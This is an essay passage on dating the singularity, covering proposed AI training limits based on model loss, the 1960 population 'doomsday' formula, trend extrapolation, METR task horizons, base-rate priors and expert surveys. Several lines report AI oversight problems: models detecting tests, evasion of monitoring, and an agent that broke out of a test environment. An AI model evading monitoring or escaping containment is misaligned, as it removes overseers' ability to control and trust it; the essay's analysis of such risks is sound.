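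and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The appeal of this measure is that it has kept improving along with general ability, while developers have outgrown one benchmark after another.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him admitting that he does not know what these abilities will be. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's aims to become less reliable, and models to detect more often that they are being tested. Companies would therefore agree not to pass a first limit until they had, for example, a successor to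 monitoring models' written reasoning. They might have to agree quickly, because at the recent rate estimated by Cotra and Denain, about 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in seven weeks. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take eleven months.

Under the proposal, people would stop at a numerical limit on ability without knowing what lies beyond it. This is a reasonable response to ignorance, but it gives no guidance on which number to choose. The limit also does not reveal a system's goals, so the monitoring condition is at least as important.

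Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on loss would ignore reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first. He also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement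 learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce systems with unintended aims. If he is right, a limit meant to reduce one kind of uncertainty could increase uncertainty about what AI systems aim to do.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a comic example of how to cheat. A very capable model that refused to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to something that occurs in the test text. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Comparing companies is also difficult, since they divide text into tokens differently. If two models both give a word a total log-loss of 1.4, the one that treats it as a single token has a loss of 1.4 per token, and the one that splits it into two has 0.7. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens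 per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than they are. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

A harder problem is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or somebody stole the methods, AI ability could jump to nearly the level it would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues also think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build more intelligent systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because it would provide some extra time and companies could improve the standard later, but they prefer limits that also cover new training methods.

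Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to what people want to know about pace and control, but harder to reduce to one number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, whatever the model's measured ability.

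OpenAI says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so Downes was too harsh in calling its principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. In September, after one of its agents had broken out of a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". Vinge would have expected that cost, and thought it would defeat any agreement on limits.

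## Dating the event by extending a trend

The most common way to date the singularity is to find something that has grown regularly, fit a curve to its past growth and extend the curve. Some forecasters choose the date at which the curve goes to infinity, and others the date at which it reaches a level they consider decisive, such as the computing power of a human brain. Both groups assume that whatever caused the past growth will keep operating. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened.

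### The population forecast of 1960

The population hyperbola that Thorstad cites, which reaches infinity in 2026, comes from a November 1960 paper in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Von Foerster, a physicist, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, his colleagues at the University of Illinois. The paper uses the same kind of equation as many models of the singularity, although it is not about AI.

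Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which produces an S-curve. Von Foerster's group thought this was reasonable for fruit flies in a milk bottle but perhaps not for people, who can talk to each other and cooperate against nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster. So they let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to estimates covering nearly two thousand years. They got

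N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, and each doubling takes about half of that time. (The paper gives 0.445 of it, apparently by mistake, since its own equation leads to 0.50.)

The table compares the formula with World Bank figures from *Population, Total for World*, a series in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

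| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 1970 | 3.28 billion | 3.68 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.44 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.30 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.16 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.00 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
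| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.85 billion | 14.4% | 0.8% |

For more than thirty years, the formula slightly underestimated world population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The formula's figures overtook the real population around that time and were soon far above it.

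The formula's error appeared much earlier in the growth rates than in the totals. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak at a little over 2 percent a year in 1963, whereas the formula needs growth to keep rising. By the mid-1970s the actual rate had fallen below the formula's. The totals did not reveal this for another two decades, because the actual population had already risen above the formula's figure. In 1990 the formula's total was closer to the truth than it had been in 1960, but its growth rate was a full percentage point too high.

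The cause was a fall in births. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts today's global birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births instead of too many. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) gives an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In von Foerster's feedback loop, more people made life better, and better lives led to more people. The first effect arguably continued after 1960, since the world became richer and better fed as its population grew, but the second stopped when richer families chose to have fewer children.

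### What the error band left out

The paper gave its date an error of plus or minus five and a half years, so nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The error range runs until the middle of 2032, so strictly the prediction has not yet expired. But for population to go to infinity by then on this kind of curve, it would already have to be growing by about 18 percent a year, and it is growing by less than 1 percent.

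The band shows how far imprecise population estimates could move the date if the formula is right. It does not include the chance that people will start to behave differently. The paper's other argument for its accuracy has the same gap. Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates converged as data accumulated, which is good evidence that one process was at work from Charlemagne to Napoleon, but all three rulers lived before the fall in birth rates that ended it.

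The authors knew the formula had limits. For fun, they extended it backwards to a population of one and got a date about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

Von Foerster and his colleagues may not have meant the date as a forecast. In 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall reviewed the formula's successes and failure in *Science*, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and took its larger point to be that past data cannot predict a system that adapts. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), written when the paper came out, had already reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

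The paper mostly supports Rocha. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding population steady, which it says would require cutting the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much, largely because of decisions made by individual families, though population is still growing, partly because people live longer. But the paper also claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years, and expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. It is most fairly read as a conditional forecast, which applied only if population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", as the subtitle puts it, and population has not grown that way since.

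Every extended trend has a condition like this, whether or not its author states it. A close fit shows that the condition held in the past. To estimate how likely it is to hold in future, a forecaster has to know what has been driving the growth and what could stop it.

### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart of accelerating change is "Countdown to Singularity". For each milestone, such as the first cells, agriculture or the telephone, the horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

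In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about AI, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before its publication. When he extended the line to the month before he wrote, he found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium, arguing that somebody who drew the chart in 1800 would have found the singularity happening in 1800.

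Suppose, for example, that the milestones on a list happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. Each is followed by a gap half as long as its age, so plotting gap against age gives a straight line. If the pattern continues, infinitely many milestones fall before the present and none after it. The line has to end on the day somebody draws the chart, because the chart measures age from that day. A historian in 1800 who listed events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years before 1800 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1800.

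Kelly was wrong, though, to think that any exponential trend would look like this. If milestones came at regular intervals, the line would be flat, and if the gaps shrank exponentially, the points would form a curve. A straight sloping line means that the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before some date, which is hyperbolic growth. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis* makes this point, and adds that Kurzweil does not seem to have recognised that the curve has a true singular point. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes how the Russian physicist Alexander Panov took the same kind of data and plotted one divided by each gap. This gives the number of major changes per year, which rises ever more steeply towards the present.

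One can avoid Kelly's problem by treating the end date as unknown, as von Foerster's group did, and finding the date that makes the points line up best. For Kurzweil's milestones, that date is about 2029. This is a real estimate, but it depends entirely on which events are on the list.

Kurzweil rejected the extended chart. In an email to Drum and again in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he wrote that nobody can validly extend a line whose time axis is logarithmic, and that the chart was meant only to show that change had sped up in the past. To make a forecast, he wrote, one should use an ordinary time axis and check that the technology will not hit a limit. On such an axis, an exponential trend in computing power per dollar, for example, appears as a straight line if the power is on a logarithmic scale. That is correct, but it means that the "Countdown to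 Singularity" chart cannot be used to date the singularity, and Kurzweil's dates have to rest on his figures for computing.

He also agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event. He made the same point as his lily-pad parable with the example of the early internet. Its growth from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 interested only a few thousand people, but its growth from 10 million to 80 million had far greater effects.

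The more damaging criticism is that the trend depends on which milestones an author chooses. People know and care more about recent times, so a modern author may list the telephone and the computer separately but treat hundreds of thousands of years of improvements to stone tools as one event. If an author picks five events from between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, five from between 10,000 and 1,000, and five from between 1,000 and 100, the chart will show a steady acceleration whatever actually happened.

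Kurzweil answered with a second chart, which combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All of them showed much the same acceleration. This counters the suspicion that he picked events to fit his theory well, but it does little to address the problem of perspective, because the people who made the lists were all looking back from about the same time. Lists drawn up in 1700 or 1850 would be a better test. If events on those lists also crowd together just before the date of writing, at least part of the acceleration comes from how people remember history.

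### World output

Economic output avoids some of these problems, because economists can at least try to estimate it in the same way for every period. In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. A plague or an unusually inventive century affects what comes after it, so Roodman included random shocks that feed into later growth, whereas von Foerster's group had treated each gap between their curve and the data as an isolated error. Roodman's model produces a range of possible histories, each with its own date for infinite output, and the median date was 2047.

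We can check this against recent growth. On a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019, output would have been growing in 2019 by about 3.6 percent a year if its yearly increase is proportional to the square of output. The rate would have been about 7 percent if the increase is proportional to output raised to the power of 1.5. World output was growing by about 3 percent, and it had grown faster in the 1960s. As with population, the growth rate had stopped following the curve long before the predicted date.

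Roodman found that growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution than his model predicted, and slower in recent decades. He took the infinity his model projected as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century or two of steady growth suggests, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the model could produce a collapse as well as an explosion.

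The same fall in birth rates helps explain the slowdown, because extra output no longer led to as many extra people who might have ideas. AI could restore the feedback, since extra output can pay for more machine researchers. If it does, Roodman's curve may again be a useful guide. But we cannot predict whether or when that will happen from the figures for ancient and medieval output that dominate his data.

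The economist William Nordhaus worked out what patterns should appear in the statistics if computers were about to cause runaway growth, then looked for them, mostly in American data, instead of fitting a curve to the distant past. His paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", was published in its final form in 2021.

Whether growth takes off depends largely on whether people and businesses substitute computing for other things as it gets cheaper. Suppose output of information goods grows by 10 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If information goods make up 5 percent of the economy, total growth is about 1.5 percent. If they make up half, it is 5.5 percent. Their share therefore has to rise for growth to take off. It could instead fall, as agriculture's did when food became cheap and people spent their money on other things, and the slow-growing industries would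 then determine the overall rate. Nordhaus applied similar reasoning to production, where capital such as computers and software would have to replace workers. If that happened, productivity, wages and the stock of capital should all grow at an increasing rate, and a rising share of national income should go to the owners of capital.

Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for instance, had slowed. Two were positive, because capital's share of income had risen and so had information technology's share of capital. Both shares were rising so slowly that, if past trends continued, they would take about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity.

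Nordhaus's tests are less likely to mislead than a fitted curve because they cover the mechanism as well as the result. But his data end before the AI boom, and extrapolating a slow trend for a century is no safer than von Foerster's extrapolation of a fast one. The tests would also give a late warning if AI advanced suddenly inside a few companies, before the effects appeared in national statistics.

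### How the hardware dates turned out

Forecasters who rely on hardware estimate how much computing a brain does and when machines will match it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina with about a billion calculations a second, and he scaled this up to 10¹³ for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. Ten years later he raised the estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ but moved the date for cheap machines up to the 2020s, because computers had been improving faster than he had assumed.

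The table compares these dates, and those of Kurzweil and Vinge, with what happened.

| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: supercomputer with 10¹³ calculations a second | 2010 | Reached in 2000 |
| Moravec, 1988: personal computer with 10¹³ | 2030 | Reached in about 2017, using a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap machine with 10¹⁴ | 2020s | Reached in about 2020, for low-precision arithmetic |
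| Kurzweil, 2005: supercomputer with 10¹⁶ | About 2010 | Reached in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: $1,000 computer with 10¹⁶ | About 2020 | Missed; still several times short in 2025, even at very low precision |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Window still open |

These are impressive as forecasts of hardware, because few people predict anything in technology this well over twenty or thirty years. Moravec was too cautious in 1988, and Kurzweil was right about supercomputers but too optimistic about cheap machines.

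Hardware trends were much less useful for dating machine intelligence. The largest computers passed the human brain's computing power in 2000 by Moravec's first estimate, and in 2011 by Kurzweil's. No machine could think like a person in either year, because nobody yet knew how to write or train one. The trend was sound, but it did not show where the important threshold lay. Moravec partly allowed for this in 1988, when he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, well after his date for the hardware.

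Still, computing power was a relevant quantity to extrapolate. Neural networks were an old idea that began to work well once researchers had enough computing power to train large ones, and today's AI depends on enormous amounts of it. A forecaster in 1993 who looked only at how well AI programs understood language would probably have chosen a much later date than Vinge did.

Vinge's 25-year window for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence closes in 2030, four years from now. Machines now plainly work at a very high level in some fields. Li and colleagues report that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, though it withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. That is more than most people in 1993 would have predicted for 2026. If greater-than-human intelligence does arrive by 2030, Vinge will deserve credit, though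 less than if he had named a single year.

### The length of the tasks AI can finish

Forecasters now often extend a trend in what AI systems can do, which is more directly related to the event than the number of calculations computers can perform. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent can complete half the time. METR estimates it from a set of mostly software tasks by fitting a curve to how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

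In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and closer to every four months since 2024. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about an hour. A person's working month is about 167 hours, which is a little over seven doublings away. AI would reach it in mid-2029 at the slower pace, or in the second half of 2027 at the faster one.

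Over the first year, the faster pace gave the better forecast. Starting from one hour in February 2025, seven-month doublings give about 3.3 hours a year later, and four-month doublings give 8. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. But the 95 percent interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, and METR warned that the result was very noisy because the model could do nearly all of the tasks in the set. That interval spans about four doublings, or sixteen months of progress even at the faster pace.

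METR can reduce the noise in its test by adding longer tasks, but other weaknesses would remain. A system that fails half the time is not much use for work that nobody checks, and horizons at 80 percent reliability are several times shorter. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are uncertain too. When METR compared contractors with the people who maintained a piece of software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. An AI that matches a newcomer's day of work may therefore match only an hour or two of an expert's.

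These errors don't matter much for the slope if they affect every model equally. If all the horizons are ten times too long, the doubling time is unchanged, and a forecast of when AI will reach a given true length is off by only a little over three doublings, or about thirteen months at the faster pace. The errors matter a great deal if they change as tasks get longer, for example because long projects involve more messy work that nobody can score automatically.

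The choice of curve matters even more. In the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic allowed for the possibility that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out that the starting horizon hardly affects the date in such a model. The 45 months are the same whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day, so the date depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling is faster than the last.

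Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell steady progress from acceleration. In the version of their software model in which each improvement raises ability by 10 percent, the observer needs to see about 29 improvements for a 5 percent error rate. These take about 11 months on average, and the model reaches its singular point after 17 months, so nearly two-thirds of the time would be gone before the observer could be reasonably sure that progress was accelerating. This observer also has big advantages over a real one, such as seeing every improvement as it arrives and knowing in advance how strong any acceleration would be. METR, by contrast, has data on only a few dozen models, measured with wide error bars.

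Even if the curve were certain, nobody would know which horizon amounts to a singularity. An agent that could finish a month-long programming project might speed up AI research a great deal, or it might leave people to do the part that limits the pace, such as deciding which projects to pursue. The trend is most useful for predicting what agents will be able to do next year on work similar to the tests. It will also get harder to measure as tasks get longer. Once the horizon reached a year, METR would need a year to time a person on a task of that length, and at the faster pace the horizon would by then have grown to eight years.

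## Dating the event by base rates and expert judgement

A forecaster who distrusts fitted curves can still try to date the singularity from expert opinion or from a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened before. Neither method needs a theory of how the singularity would come about. But a base rate depends on which events the forecaster counts as comparable, and experts' answers depend heavily on the question's wording.

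### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for things that have never happened. Suppose an event has the same chance of happening every year, but we have no idea what that chance is, so we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If n years pass without the event, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it happens in the next year at

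1 / (n + 2)

We would get this answer by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without, and taking the fraction of years in which the event happened.

AI research became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and seventy years have passed without a singularity. The chance for next year is therefore 1/72. For the next ten years, we multiply together the chances that each year passes without the event:

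71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

That leaves 10/81, or about 12 percent, for a singularity within ten years.

Another forecaster might start counting in 2012, when deep learning made its breakthrough, because earlier programs worked so differently. Fourteen years without a singularity give a chance of 10/25, or 40 percent. Someone who counts the roughly five thousand years since the invention of writing gets 10/5,011, or 0.2 percent. The highest answer is two hundred times the lowest, although all three forecasters accept the same facts and use the same rule. They differ only in their reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable, and the rule provides no way to choose one. Hanson's growth modes are another reference class, with only two past jumps.

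The rule also starts from an absurdly high probability. With no years on record, someone applying it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have put the chance of a singularity at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten years. Counting in months would have given a 50 percent chance within the first month. This high starting point still raises today's figure of 12 percent somewhat.

### Davidson's attempt to discipline the choice

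Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the idea behind Laplace's rule but replaced its starting point. He forecast AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. AGI might arrive long before a singularity, or without one. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received a yearly report on the amount of AI research, the computing power behind it and whether AGI existed yet, but heard nothing else about what AI systems could do.

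This person's forecast depends on four choices:

- the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures
- how quickly failures should lower that chance
- the date from which to count
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in computing power

If a trial is a year, the first-trial chance is 1/X and failures count as they do in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is

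m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Davidson chose X by thinking about reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transformed work and society. He favoured first-trial chances between 1/1,000 and 1/100. Applying the formula to the ten years after 2026 gives:

| First-trial chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
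|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date changes the estimate from Laplace's rule more than threefold, but it matters little when the first-trial chance is low. Most of the disagreement is now about the first-trial chance, which is easier to discuss because people can compare AGI with other technologies and explain why they find 1/100 or 1/1,000 more reasonable. Davidson admits that the choice is still highly subjective.

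The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in computing power, a decade of fast growth contains many more than ten trials. In Davidson's central case, this definition raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 15 percent. After weighting the versions and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

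His framework also shows that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against building it soon. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Anyone who considers AGI extremely unlikely in the next decade therefore needs some other reason, such as having expected from the start that it would take many centuries.

Davidson meant these figures as a starting point, to which a forecaster should add evidence about what AI can do. For example, a forecaster might think recent AI progress is ten times as likely if AGI is less than a decade away as if it is not. Nobody has measured this factor, so ten is only an illustration. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a starting chance of 2.6 percent to 21 percent, 12 percent to 58 percent, and 40 percent to 87 percent. People who agree about the new evidence can therefore still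 reach very different forecasts if they start with different base rates.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports polls from 2012 and 2013 on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Respondents put the chance of superintelligence at 10 percent within two years of machines reaching that level and 75 percent within thirty.

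Besides the low response rate that Fisher and Severini criticised, the poll had an unusual mix of respondents. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 were among the most-cited AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference on general AI and tended to give earlier dates. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. None of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, two-thirds thought it more than twenty-five years away, and a quarter said it would never come.

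The AI Impacts surveys asked about the intelligence explosion itself. They presented the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They then asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the first round, in 2016:

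| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of the researchers thought Good's argument had at least roughly even odds of being right, but fewer than a third thought it likely.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the median answer was still about even in 2022 and 2023. But respondents in 2023 gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date from the 2022 survey. That date had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022.

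The researchers surveyed did not expect a singularity to follow human-level machines at once. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of such machines, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. For the arrival of machines vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10 and 60 percent. Researchers expected human-level machines sooner than they had before, but their views on what would follow had hardly changed.

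Expected timelines did not shorten steadily before that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019, found that researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. Those who had also answered in 2016 had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

### How the wording moves the dates

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of human-level machines to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half what the chance would be in 10, 20 and 50 years. Although both questions were about the same information, respondents gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years when asked the first and within 34 years when asked the second. That difference is larger than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date of 2047 comes from weighting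 both sets of answers equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

Describing the event differently had an even bigger effect. The date for even odds was 2047 for automating every task, but 2116 for automating every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when automation would be possible.

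A change in the average date is still informative when the survey's wording stays the same, as it did between 2022 and 2023. The date itself is much less reliable. The same survey produced both 2047 and 2116, so a forecaster who quotes only 2047 is selecting one of its two answers.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting shorter-term events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

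The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. If we include the 20 percent chance that it does not happen, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, and a 50 percent chance only by the late 2050s.

Another question, closer to the singularity, used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 percent chance of being at level 9 in 2040 and an 11 percent chance of being at level 10. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of humans, so the second figure is probably these surveys' closest estimate for his event. It is not an exact match, because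 a change that large could still be predictable. Experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier had both raised their expectations, superforecasters by about twice as much.

The panel has also had trouble with wording. For an earlier question, its members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two can differ, since someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 percent for rapid progress.

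### Why researchers disagree

Surveys collect many estimates but few of the reasons behind them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to interviews and spoke to the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

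Only two interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and the most common constraint mentioned was a shortage of computing power. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lay in recognising good ideas, since AI systems can already produce plenty of bad ones.

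Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers could know more because they see progress earlier, and one described watching one objection after another turn out to be false. It could also be that people who already believe in fast progress join these companies, which need to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive, since colleagues might think them crackpots for raising the subject, according to one interviewee. The divide is not absolute, since Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously enough to plan for it, include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

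Field and colleagues did not choose their 25 interviewees at random, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts do not show how common each opinion is. The interviews are more useful for identifying the questions people would have to settle to agree. One such question, whether AI can judge which experiments are worth running, is much easier to study than whether there will be a singularity.

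### What close observers and forecasting sites are predicting

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This forecast gives an earliest date but no probability, so it cannot turn out to be wrong. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate that Patel also published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

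The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses a prediction that nobody can grade until somebody decides what AGI means. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report normally grades its own predictions strictly, and counted only two of the previous year's ten as fully correct.

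| Forecast | Event | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Machines can do most jobs as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
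| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. For example, the automated coder Kokotajlo forecasts could arrive in 2028 and full automation in 2040. None of the dates is for the singularity as Vinge described it.

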